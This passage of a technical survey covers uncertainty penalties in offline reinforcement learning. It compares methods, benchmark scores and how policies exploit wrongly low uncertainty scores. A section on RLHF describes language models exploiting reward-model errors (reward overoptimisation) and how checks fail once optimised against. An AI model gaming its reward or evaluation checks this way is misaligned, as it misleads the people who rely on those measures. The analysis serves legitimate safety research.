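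NUNO subtracts η from the reward as a penalty, giving r − λη, and stops a rollout when the sum of η along it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it computes the same sum for logged sequences of equal length and averages the largest sums, a statistic known as conditional value at risk. The user chooses what share of the sums to average.

The table below averages the individual scores that Koprulu and colleagues report for the D4RL locomotion tasks. Each column covers three simulated robots, and a score of 100 is expert level. The datasets differ in the policy that produced them. TATU adds truncation to MOPO, and MOBILE penalises value estimates on which an ensemble of models disagrees.

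| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 18.9 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 69.4 |
| MOReL | 31.0 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 97.8 |
| MOPO with TATU | 25.2 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 96.3 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 |
| NUNO, true reward | 51.2 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 107.5 |
| NUNO, learned reward | 44.7 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 106.8 |

NUNO's advantage is large on random data, but MOBILE does better on the medium and medium-expert data. On NeoRL, a benchmark with logs from cautious policies, NUNO averaged 70.6 with the true reward and 68.0 with a learned one, compared with 60.7 for MOBILE.

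These results are good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for its distance score. NUNO's drift also includes basic physics, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, and its long-horizon predictions were much more accurate than an ensemble's. More accurate predictions could improve the policy even if the distance score were poor. NUNO's reported results are the best that each run reached during training, and a user could tell when a run had reached its best only by testing the policy in the environment.

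### A gradient back towards the data

A planner that improves its actions by gradient descent needs to know in which direction uncertainty falls. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, learn this direction without learning the distance itself. They begin with a smoothed squared distance from x, a state-action pair, to the logged pairs xᵢ:

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ² ) + C.

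As σ shrinks, this approaches half the squared distance to the nearest logged pair. Up to a constant, it also equals −σ² log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the distribution of the data after adding Gaussian noise. To learn the gradient of log p_σ, a network is trained to take a logged pair with noise added and predict the step back to the original pair, divided by σ². This is called *score matching* because statisticians call the gradient a score.

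The planner starts with a large σ and gradually reduces it. Suppose the logs contain mugs at positions −1 and 1. With σ = 2, the smoothed distance is smallest at 0, where there are no data. With σ = 0.1, its minima are almost exactly at −1 and 1. Suh and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the exact smoothed distance ends at a logged point as σ goes to zero, but the learned gradient only approximates the exact one.

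They also use distance to bound the model's error. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at x is at most the error at the nearest logged pair plus L times the distance to that pair. They suggest estimating L from slopes between logged pairs, but those slopes don't limit how fast the error rises elsewhere, such as when the mug goes over the edge of the table.

Suh and colleagues tested their method, Score-Guided Planning, on swinging up a pole on a cart over 60 time steps. Their planner stayed inside the region covered by data, while a planner without a penalty left it. With ensemble variance as the penalty, gradient-based planning did worse than a much slower method that samples many plans. They suspect that ensemble variance has local minima away from the data, where gradient descent gets stuck.

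The learned gradient is less useful for triggering a stop. Its length could serve as a rough measure of distance from the logged data, but that length is zero midway between two logged points, which is the least familiar position between them.

### Penalties without a dynamics model

Model-free methods can penalise unfamiliar actions directly, as random network distillation does. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses nearest-neighbour distances instead. His method, Geo-IQL, builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never estimates values for actions outside the logs. It computes the penalty for each logged pair before training:

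1. Join the normalised state and the raw action into one vector, and calculate its average distance Ũ to the ten nearest logged pairs.
2. Find τ, the distance below which 30% of the logged pairs lie.
3. Standardise the distance as U = (Ũ − τ)/m, where m is the median of |Ũ − τ| over the dataset. The median keeps a few extreme pairs from setting the scale.
4. If U is positive, subtract λU(2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) from the reward.

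With U = 1 the penalty is 1.25λ, and with U = 3 it is about 4.9λ. The standardisation lets the same settings work for robots whose states have different units, but it removes information about overall coverage. If every distance in the dataset doubled, τ and m would double too, and the penalties would stay the same.

The algorithm penalises only logged pairs, although Wanjari justifies the penalty by arguing that making it proportional to distance gives a lower bound on the value of new actions. In effect, the algorithm lowers the value of rare logged behaviour, including a successful recovery from a bad grip.

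On medium-replay data for a hopping robot, Geo-IQL scored 98.9 and IQL 80.1, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 21.8 over five runs. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is promising but uncertain. Scores for the cheetah and the walking robot hardly changed.

Wanjari also trained a policy on hospital records of sepsis patients to choose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. Compared with IQL, agreement with clinicians rose from 75.0% to 86.4% at the end of treatment but fell from 68.7% to 64.2% overall. Average deviation from the clinicians' doses increased for both fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The claim that the policy improves on clinicians rests on its own value function, which assigns its actions slightly higher values than theirs. A value function that overestimates the policy's actions would give the same result, so these results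 don't establish that patients would do better.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* against penalising every unfamiliar action, because some are improvements. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One learns from the logged actions given the state, and the other from the logged states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise in a single step and measures how far the result is from the original. It treats the action as unfamiliar if this error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the logged data.

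A dynamics model then predicts the next state after the unfamiliar action. If that state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action leads to, training pulls the unfamiliar action's Q-value towards a target that includes a bonus. Otherwise, training pulls it towards the lowest possible return. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, especially with suboptimal data.

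Values are more reliable in familiar states, so it makes sense to judge an action by the state it leads to. This requires the dynamics model to predict the outcome of an action that the logs don't contain. If it wrongly predicts that the flung mug lands in the rack, the action gets a bonus because the predicted state is familiar and valuable. Checking that state can't reveal the error. MOPO's penalty applies to the state and action that go into the prediction, so it could catch the error if u were high there.

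### When the score is slightly wrong

A small error in the uncertainty score changes a penalty only slightly, but it can trigger a stop and greatly reduce the return. Suppose a route earns 1 per step, γ = 0.9, and one step has a score of 0.19, just below a threshold of 0.20. If the score rises to 0.21, a penalty with λ = 9 lowers the return from that step onward by another 0.18. Under MOReL's stopping rule with κ = 1, the same return falls from 10 to −8.

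Larger errors can reverse the comparison. If the step's true uncertainty is 0.9 but the estimate is 0.5, the stop still triggers, while the penalty falls from 8.1 to 4.5 and a high predicted return may outweigh it. The score has to be accurate only near the threshold for a stop to work, but roughly accurate everywhere for a penalty. However, a stop gives no protection once the estimate falls below the threshold.

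Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty also lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. A stop prevents this even when the detour is short and worthwhile. NUNO cuts rollouts short without assigning a low reward, which is milder than MOReL's rule. This removes unreliable simulated data but doesn't by itself lower the value of the states just before the cut.

It is unclear from the experiments which approach is better. In the comparison by Kidambi and colleagues, which used an earlier release of D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO scored higher on all four cheetah datasets and MOReL on the other eight, but the two methods also differ in their uncertainty estimates, policy learning and rollout lengths. TATU's improvement on MOPO is better evidence that adding truncation to a penalty helps, because both methods use ensembles and the same kind of reward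 penalty.

### Choosing λ without the environment

In theory λ = γV_max, which is 99 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. That value assumes that u bounds the total variation distance. MOPO's u is in different units and has no such guarantee, so Yu and colleagues tune λ. For most D4RL datasets they tried two penalties and two rollout lengths, trained three policies for each combination, and kept the settings with the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues also set their hyperparameters by running policies in the true environment. This is easy with a simulated cheetah, but the mug robot would have to run a dozen policies on real mugs, some trained with too small a penalty.

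The designer can't choose λ from the learned model alone. Raising λ never increases a policy's penalised return, so choosing the λ that maximises this return would always favour zero. Percentiles and conditional value at risk give thresholds that adapt to the dataset, but the designer still has to choose the percentile, and NUNO also needs a λ. The designer could replace λ with a limit on total uncertainty, but would then have to choose that limit.

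Held-out transitions offer a partial check. Comparing u with the model's error on randomly held-out transitions tests only familiar situations. A more informative test leaves out a whole region, such as every mug at the left end of the table. The designer trains the model on the rest and raises λ until the penalty covers the error in the omitted region. This needs no new trials, but it assumes that the model fails in much the same way in other unfamiliar situations.

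## Can a policy exploit the places where the score is wrongly low?

A policy trained on estimated value minus a penalty can gain from errors in either one. Write the estimated value of an action as its true value Q(a) plus an error e(a). With penalty weight λ, the policy maximises

Q(a) + e(a) − λu(a).

Among actions with similar true values, the policy picks the one with the largest e(a) − λu(a), so it tends to pick an action whose value the network overestimates and whose uncertainty the score underestimates.

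Suppose the mug robot can place a mug carefully or throw it in any of 1,000 ways. Placing is worth 0.8, which the value function predicts correctly, and a penalty of 0.05 leaves 0.75. Every throw is worth only 0.2, but the value function predicts 0.9 for half of them. The penalty is 0.7 for 99% of the throws, enough to cover the error, and 0 for a random 1%. A throw beats placing only if its value is overestimated and its penalty is 0, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 throws beats placing is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, so the robot almost certainly throws the mug even though the score is right for 99% of throws.

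The probability of failure rises with the number of options the policy searches, from 5% with ten throws to 39% with a hundred. A real network makes similar errors on similar throws, so 1,000 throws give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of failure. But a policy with continuous actions and many time steps has far more than 1,000 options.

The same score would work much better for monitoring situations that arise independently of it, such as mugs that a customer puts on the table. At the same error rate, it would miss about 1% of the unfamiliar ones, and a test on held-out examples would measure that rate correctly. The test does not predict what happens once a policy optimises against the score. In the example, every throw that beats placing has a wrong score.

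### Why a larger penalty may not help

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) examines the effect of raising the penalty weight λ in the penalised reward r − λu. As λ grows, r matters less and the policy approaches the *minimal-uncertainty policy*, which would be optimal if the reward were −u. A large λ therefore makes an action more attractive when its u is wrongly low, though a small λ leaves the policy free to exploit errors in the estimated value.

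In the example, about ten throws have a score of 0, so they go unpenalized however much the penalties are multiplied. Placing has a small positive penalty, so multiplying all penalties by more than 12 lowers its penalized value below 0.2. The robot then prefers a throw with a score of 0 to placing, even if the value function correctly rates that throw at 0.2.

A policy that only minimizes uncertainty can be useless even when the score is accurate. If the arm mostly hovers over the table in the logged data, hovering may have the lowest uncertainty, so the arm would never pick up a mug.

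The argument doesn't prove that every intermediate weight λ fails. If the actions with wrongly low scores also have low estimated values, an intermediate λ can work. But the designer has no setting to fall back on when the score is unreliable.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' alternative, deep-SPIBB, extends a family of methods called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It leaves the value target unpenalised and limits how far the policy can depart from the behaviour policy π_b, which it estimates from the logs. In each state it maximises the average estimated value subject to

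Σ u(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Changing an action's probability uses more of the allowance ε when the action's uncertainty is high. At ε = 0, the policy imitates the logs, as long as the scores are positive.

Suppose the operator placed the mug 99% of the time and threw it 1% of the time, with scores of 0.1 for placing and 1 for throwing. Moving probability m from placing to throwing uses 1.1m of the allowance, so with ε = 0.11 the policy can throw at most 11% of the time. If the score for throwing is wrongly 0, the same ε lets the policy throw every time. Lowering ε to 0.01 restores the 11% limit, because taking probability away from placing still uses some of the allowance. The designer still has to find that value of ε.

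The score is u(s)/√π_b(a|s). If u(s) were based on visit counts, it would be c/√n(s), and the score would be the usual c/√n(s,a). Brandfonbrener and colleagues compute u(s) with an ensemble of five networks, so their experiments test ways of using a score but don't test a single-model score.

They also set ε separately for training and for the final policy. With a training ε of 0, the value function estimates the return of the logged behaviour, and the final policy then improves on that behaviour once. This prevents repeated maximisation from compounding errors in the value function.

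They tested the methods on three kinds of task:

- **Cartpole**, in which the agent balances a pole and the state is a few numbers. Both penalties and deep-SPIBB did much better than methods without an uncertainty score.
- **Catch**, a simple game with images as input and only 2,000 logged transitions. The penalty method did badly, while deep-SPIBB roughly matched conservative Q-learning and BCQ, a method that excludes actions rare in the logs.
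- **Atari games**, with 1% of a standard dataset. The penalty method never reached the score of plain imitation. Deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as imitation, about the same as conservative Q-learning.

Deep-SPIBB beat the penalty on all ten types of dataset in cartpole and catch with separate values of ε, and on nine with a single ε. All the methods had access to the same uncertainty estimates, so this is good evidence that a poor score harms the constraint less than it harms the penalty.

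The Deep-SPIBB results are weaker evidence that the score contributes much on hard tasks. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, using 1/√π_b(a|s) alone, without any state uncertainty, worked better than a network trained to score states and actions together. Much of the protection may therefore come from staying close to the logged behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also chose each method's settings by running the policies in the environment, as Yu and colleagues did for MOPO. Deep-SPIBB also works only with a finite set of actions, and falling back to imitation helps only if the logged behaviour is acceptable.

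### When the dynamics score is right and the value is wrong

A score for a dynamics model measures errors in the model's predictions, but the value function can also be wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) shows that methods such as MOPO can fail even with a perfect model, because they train on short simulated rollouts.

Suppose the logs contain gripper positions up to 10 cm from the rack, each step moves the gripper by at most 1 cm, and each rollout has five steps. A position 15 cm away can only appear at the end of a rollout. Training uses its value in the target for the previous position but never updates the value at 15 cm. Sims and colleagues call such states **edge-of-reach**. If the network overestimates the value of one, nothing corrects the error, and the policy learns to move the gripper there. With γ = 0.99, an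 overestimate of 10 adds 9.9 to the target one step earlier and about 9.6 to the estimate four steps earlier. Because the network generalises between nearby states, these increases can raise the value at the edge further.

To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics. Methods that penalise model uncertainty then have nothing to penalise, so they all become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a strong method of this type, with reach-aware value learning (RAVL), which Sims and colleagues proposed. Each figure is an average over three D4RL datasets.

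| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The perfect model ruined the walker's policy and most of the hopper's, but did little harm to the cheetah's. In a small two-dimensional task, giving the algorithm the correct values at edge-of-reach states fixed the failure, although these were only 0.4% of training states.

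The overestimation on D4RL can't be explained by the policy exploiting model errors. Without a penalty, the estimated values rose above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, that would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the rewards in the learned model averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the true ones. MOPO's penalty was moderately correlated with RAVL's measure of value uncertainty. Sims and colleagues therefore suggest that dynamics penalties work on D4RL largely by accident, because they keep the policy away from the edge. That conclusion may not hold for tasks with less accurate models, where both kinds of error matter.

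RAVL trains at least ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The value functions disagree most at states that training never updates. A single-model score could serve the same purpose if the designer fitted it to the states that training does update. A score based on distance from the logs would also stay high near the edge, even with a perfect model, because it measures coverage rather than the model's error.

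### Model exploitation on a real robot

A learner that can still collect data has another way to correct wrongly low scores. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe model exploitation as a gap C between predicted and true return:

true return ≥ predicted return − C.

The bound on C grows with the length of the rollout and with the model's largest error in the region where the policy uses it. The method therefore stops a rollout when the uncertainty of a single step exceeds one threshold, or when the total uncertainty along the rollout exceeds another. A rollout can exceed the second threshold even if every step stays below the first. Because the bound depends on the largest error in the region, a single wrongly low score can still invalidate it.

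The policy then runs on the real robot, and the new data go into the next version of the model. If the policy has exploited an error, these data record how the robot really moves in that situation. On the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant control, this procedure needed 11 minutes of real data to produce a racing policy that substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

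This is a practical success on fast and unstable hardware, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopping rollouts and how much from refitting the model. The method also uses an ensemble. Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that uncertainty is less well understood in models that predict learned features of camera images.

### Optimising a language model against its reward model

The same selection effect occurs in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method used to train many language models. People choose between pairs of responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy on the collected choices is not enough, because optimisation pushes the language model towards responses where the reward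 model may be unreliable.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the elliptical score to this problem. The reward model's last layer computes a linear function of a feature vector e(x,y) for prompt x and response y. They derive the bound

|true reward − predicted reward| ≤ b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant,

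where M adds up eeᵀ over both responses in every comparison, plus a ridge term. The reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so M doesn't go out of date. But the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and no amount of coverage reduces the constant.

The matrix M can also make a feature look well covered when the comparisons never tested it. Suppose the features record whether a response is long and whether it is polite. In each of 99 comparisons, both responses are long and only one is polite, so their features are (1,1) and (1,0). We can learn from the choices how much people value politeness, but not how much they value length. With a ridge weight of 1, M still gives the long, impolite response a score of only 0.1, while a matrix built from the differences between paired responses would give it a score of 1. A language model could therefore exploit an error in the reward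 for length with little penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, doesn't penalise each response separately. It considers every set of last-layer weights within the confidence region and uses the one that is worst for the policy as a whole, compared with a set of reference responses. The result is

average predicted advantage − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. As in Xie and colleagues' bound on a policy's return, errors that raise some rewards and lower others can cancel, so the penalty can be smaller than the average of separate ones.

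Zhang and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure true reward. It labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which they used to train the policy. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. Under ordinary training, the smaller model's reward kept rising while the larger model's reward eventually fell, and the elliptical score rose with the gap between them. Training did not use the score, so the test shows only that the score can detect this gap.

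AdvPO does optimise against the score, and it kept the larger model's reward high and the uncertainty stable. The stable uncertainty is weak evidence that the policy didn't exploit wrongly low scores, because AdvPO penalises uncertainty directly and would keep it low either way. The larger model's reward is better evidence, though it can't reveal errors that both reward models share.

In a second experiment, the reward model learned from human choices. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses, and people decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. These are the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each pair, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarise:

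| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate elliptical penalties against no penalty | 33.5 – 27.0 | 50 – 30 |
| Separate elliptical penalties against ensemble penalties | 39.5 – 31.0 | 64 – 26 |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0 – 20.0 | 75 – 18 |
| AdvPO against no penalty, both with reference responses | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

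The reference responses account for much of the large gain on summaries. The fourth row better isolates the penalty's effect. Its two differences are 1.9 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so each is inconclusive alone, but together they are fairly good evidence that the penalty helps. The ensemble's three smaller models were together about the same size as the single reward model, so the second row doesn't show that the elliptical score would beat an ensemble of full-sized models.

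Later work changes the reference data or the form of the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the features of the language model before reinforcement learning. It first subtracts a reference vector from the feature vector, so the penalty measures deviation from the reference instead of the length of the feature vector.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the reward and replace it with the single number

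−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. For a Gaussian reward this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the designer no longer has to choose a separate λ. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the formula gives 0.035 with β = 0.05 and approaches 0.5 as β grows. But if the reward model wrongly assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, the formula gives 1 for every β. It can't supply uncertainty that is missing from the distribution.

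### Which defences hold up under optimisation?

The penalty for moving away from the original language model is a behaviour constraint. As β grows, the policy returns to the original model, so the penalty can provide the same safe fallback as deep-SPIBB. At a fixed β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(predicted reward/β) and rescales. If β = 0.05 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 relative to all the others, the odds of that response rise by a factor of about 22,000, which would take its probability from one in a million to about 2%. An error of 1 would make the same response almost certain. A behaviour constraint therefore limits exploitation reliably only when it is tight, which also limits improvement.

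Refitting on the policy's own data can remove the errors that the policy finds, but only if the data include true outcomes. In the throwing example, about five of the 1,000 throws look better than placing. If each failure corrects only the throw that was tried, the robot makes about five bad throws before it goes back to placing the mug. An offline learner can't make these corrections.

The policy's new responses can reveal errors in the reward model only if humans judge them. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) recalculates uncertainty during training by comparing each response's reward distribution with those of the policy's recent responses. This adapts the score to the current policy, but if the policy gradually moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, the responses used for comparison will increasingly be overrated too.

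Truncating rollouts limits how much model errors accumulate, but an error in a single step can still be large enough to mislead the policy. Truncation also creates edge-of-reach states unless training assigns a value where the rollout is cut off. MOReL's low-reward HALT state provides that value when a rollout stops because of uncertainty, but not when it reaches the maximum length.

A smooth score can remove the false minima that trap gradient-based planners. Suh and colleagues note that a density model with accurate likelihoods can still have inaccurate gradients. Suppose the logged data lie at x = 0 and the correct penalty is x², but the learned one is x² + 0.01 sin(100x). Its value is off by at most 0.01, but its slope is off by up to 1. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 2 gets stuck near x = 0.5. Learning the gradient itself addresses this problem, but it doesn't help when the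 features place a dangerous action next to safe ones.

A designer can also keep one score out of training and use it only to check the finished policy. If the held-out score's mistakes are independent of the training score's and affect 1% of throws, it will miss one in a hundred of the bad throws the policy chooses. Two scores computed from the same features are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because any feature collapse affects both. Repeatedly adjusting the policy until it passes the check would also optimise it against the second score.

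## How closely do the scores track real error?

Even a score that no policy has optimised against is useful only if it rises with the error that the designer cares about. There are four kinds of error that are easy to confuse, and the mug robot can have each of them without the others:

- *One-step model error* is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. If the gripper brushes a sponge, the model may be badly wrong about where the sponge lands, but the mug still reaches the rack.
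- *Value error* is the difference between Q(s,a) and the average return that really follows. If every recording stops when the arm has picked up the mug, the model can predict the picking up accurately while the value estimate is a guess.
- *Task failure* is whether an attempt fails. A wet mug slips one time in twenty, even if the model and the value function both predict exactly that rate.
- *Physical risk* is the probability of harm. A model can predict correctly that a mug pushed off the table will land on someone's foot. A gripper that closes on empty air has failed at its task but harmed nothing.

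Model error and value error vary in size, so rank correlation is a suitable measure of how well a score tracks them. It is 1 if ranking situations by score gives the same order as ranking them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A penalty also needs scores that are roughly proportional to the error, which rank correlation doesn't measure. Suppose four actions have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and true errors of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The rank correlation is 1, but a penalty weight of 250, which just covers the largest error, also penalizes the first action by 25 when its error is only 1. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, is 0.79.

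Failures and collisions are binary outcomes, so AUROC suits them, but it doesn't measure *calibration*. Predicted failure probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of attempts with a predicted probability of 20% fail. A distance in feature space is not a probability, so it has to be converted to one by fitting it to recorded failures before its calibration can be assessed.

### Recognising noise

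Many evaluations measure none of these errors and test only whether a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for DQN agents with four sources of uncertainty:

- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.
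- A deep ensemble.
- Deep kernel learning, with a Gaussian process for each action on top of learned features.
- A posterior network (PostNet), a type of evidential network. It turns the feature density for each action into a count n, then mixes the network's prediction with a very uncertain prior that counts as one observation. The prior has 1% of the weight where n is 99 and 99% where n is 0.01.

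They trained the agents on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with five random seeds. The unfamiliar states were pure Gaussian noise. Deep kernel learning and PostNet separated them very well from states in the training environment, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. This is good evidence that distance-aware scores detect inputs unlike anything in training, such as the output of a broken sensor. It is little evidence of whether they detect much smaller changes, such as a full mug among empty ones.

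In a harder test, Charpentier and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the real states, actions or transitions. Stronger noise in the states or actions lowered the reward for every method. Deep kernel learning and PostNet consistently gave higher uncertainty when the states were noisy. Noisy actions were the hardest case, and none of the methods has a guarantee for them. An agent's observations can look normal even when its motors aren't doing what the policy chose. The test compares whole environments, so it doesn't show whether the most uncertain states within one environment have the largest errors.

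Uncertainty should also fall as an agent gains experience in an unchanged environment, but only PostNet's uncertainty did. With the other methods, including deep kernel learning, it rose or failed to settle, so a threshold chosen early in training could be wrong later even if the score still worked for detecting noise.

### One-step model error

The best test of penalties against actual model error comes from Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared several statistics of an ensemble of dynamics models, including the penalties from MOPO and MOReL. First they trained the models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on logs that other policies had produced with the same robot. Then they recreated the shift that a learned policy causes itself:

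1. Train policies inside the model without any penalty.
2. Keep the five whose predicted return most exceeds their true return.
3. Run these policies in the model and record every penalty at each step.
4. Set the simulator to each of the same states, apply the same action, and compare the actual next state with the predicted one.

These are the rank correlations between penalty and error, averaged over datasets:

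| Penalty | Cheetah, other logs | Cheetah, exploiting policy | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

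A test on other logs would have overstated how well the penalties work on the states that a policy seeks out for the cheetah, but would have been about right for the hopper. The Pearson correlations for the ensemble's standard deviation were only 0.52 and 0.55 under the exploiting policies, so the penalty's size was less reliable than its ranking of states. These policies had exploited errors in the model but had not trained against the penalty. Training against it could lower the correlations further.

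Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties follow model error more closely than they follow distance from the logged data, and can be low far from the data. A low penalty there is correct if the model extrapolates well, and a distance score would then penalise good predictions. But a distance score can catch errors that all the members of an ensemble share. Which score is better depends on how often each case occurs, and we can't learn that from this experiment because every penalty in it came from an ensemble. There is less evidence for single-model scores, because Koprulu and colleagues and Tennenholtz and Mannor judged their distance penalties mainly by the return of the final policy.

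Even a score that tracks model error perfectly might not be enough to predict how well a controller performs. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) trained a model for a simulated robot that has to cross an arena without hitting obstacles. Raising the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the squared prediction error ten steps ahead from 3.42 to 1.01, but the collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. One explanation is that a planner only has to rank its options. If the model makes every route look two metres shorter than it is, the planner still picks the shortest one.

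### Value error and cheap ensembles

Measuring value error takes more work, because it requires running the policy many times from the same state. Most studies therefore use the policy's return as an indirect measure of the quality of value uncertainty. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) used this approach to test whether an approximation that needs less compute can replace an ensemble of independent value networks. Their method, MSG, trains N value networks separately and trains the policy to maximize the networks' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

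The networks in an ensemble need separate targets as well as separate weights. Many earlier methods compute one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble and train every member on it. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, sharing a target this way can turn the uncertainty penalty into a bonus.

Suppose that lowering the target at state B by 1 raises the estimate at state A by 0.5, as when a straight line pivots around a point between them. The members' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 at A, from their random starting weights, and 1 at B. With a shared target, the penalty of 1 at B raises the estimate at A by 0.5. Subtracting A's own penalty of 0.1 leaves the value at A, which is meant to be pessimistic, 0.4 too high. With separate targets, each member's error at B affects its own estimate at A before the standard deviation is calculated. The standard deviation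 at A is then √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51, and subtracting it can only lower the value. In simulations with random data and linear value functions, shared targets produced a bonus somewhere in 221 of 1,000 runs.

The hardest tests were the D4RL ant mazes, where a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from logs of walks along other routes, with a reward only at the goal. In the two large-maze tasks, MSG averaged 72.0 with 64 networks and 52.5 with four, compared with 43.6 for implicit Q-learning. Going from four networks to 64 made no noticeable difference on the locomotion tasks.

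Ghasemipour and colleagues then tried three more efficient designs. A multi-head ensemble shares all layers except the output. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network processes several inputs at once and produces an output for each. BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix among all members and rescales it with a separate pair of vectors for each member. These designs were competitive on locomotion but unreliable in the ant mazes, where they failed with most settings. Their judgement was milder in a 2021 workshop version of the paper, where they reported that some of these designs beat the best earlier methods, though not the full ensemble.

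Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a design close to BatchEnsemble. Member k has the weights

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ),

where W is shared, v_k and s_k are the member's own vectors, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights and each member adds only 512. Over 15 locomotion datasets the method averaged 83.6, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, a method with a full ensemble. A training epoch took 17.8 seconds instead of 103.

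This is a real saving, but it doesn't answer the objection. The main benchmark contains only locomotion tasks, where the efficient designs had already done well and ensemble size hardly mattered. Nguyen and colleagues also train all members on a shared target, the minimum of the members' estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that shared minimum targets matched separate ones on locomotion with four networks, but got worse on seven of twelve datasets with 64 networks. In the ant mazes, shared targets failed completely. The rank-one method also rewards the policy for choosing logged actions, so its good returns may not come from accurate uncertainty estimates.

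Neither study tests a distance-aware score, and there is almost no direct evidence that single-model scores track value error. The closest evidence comes from the cart-and-pole experiment by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, which compared uncertainty with actual value error. The UVU test measured only returns.

### Task failure

Robot policies provide better evidence because their failures can be observed directly. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) compares five scores on π₀.₅, a large pre-trained policy that turns images and written instructions into movements. The tests cover the simulated manipulation tasks of LIBERO, a version called LIBERO-plus with changes such as different lighting or camera positions, and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. The first five columns below give the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, using each attempt's average score. The last column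 gives the mean AUROC when every time step counts separately.

| Score | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Pen lid | Ethernet | Mean | Mean, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance, vision features | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
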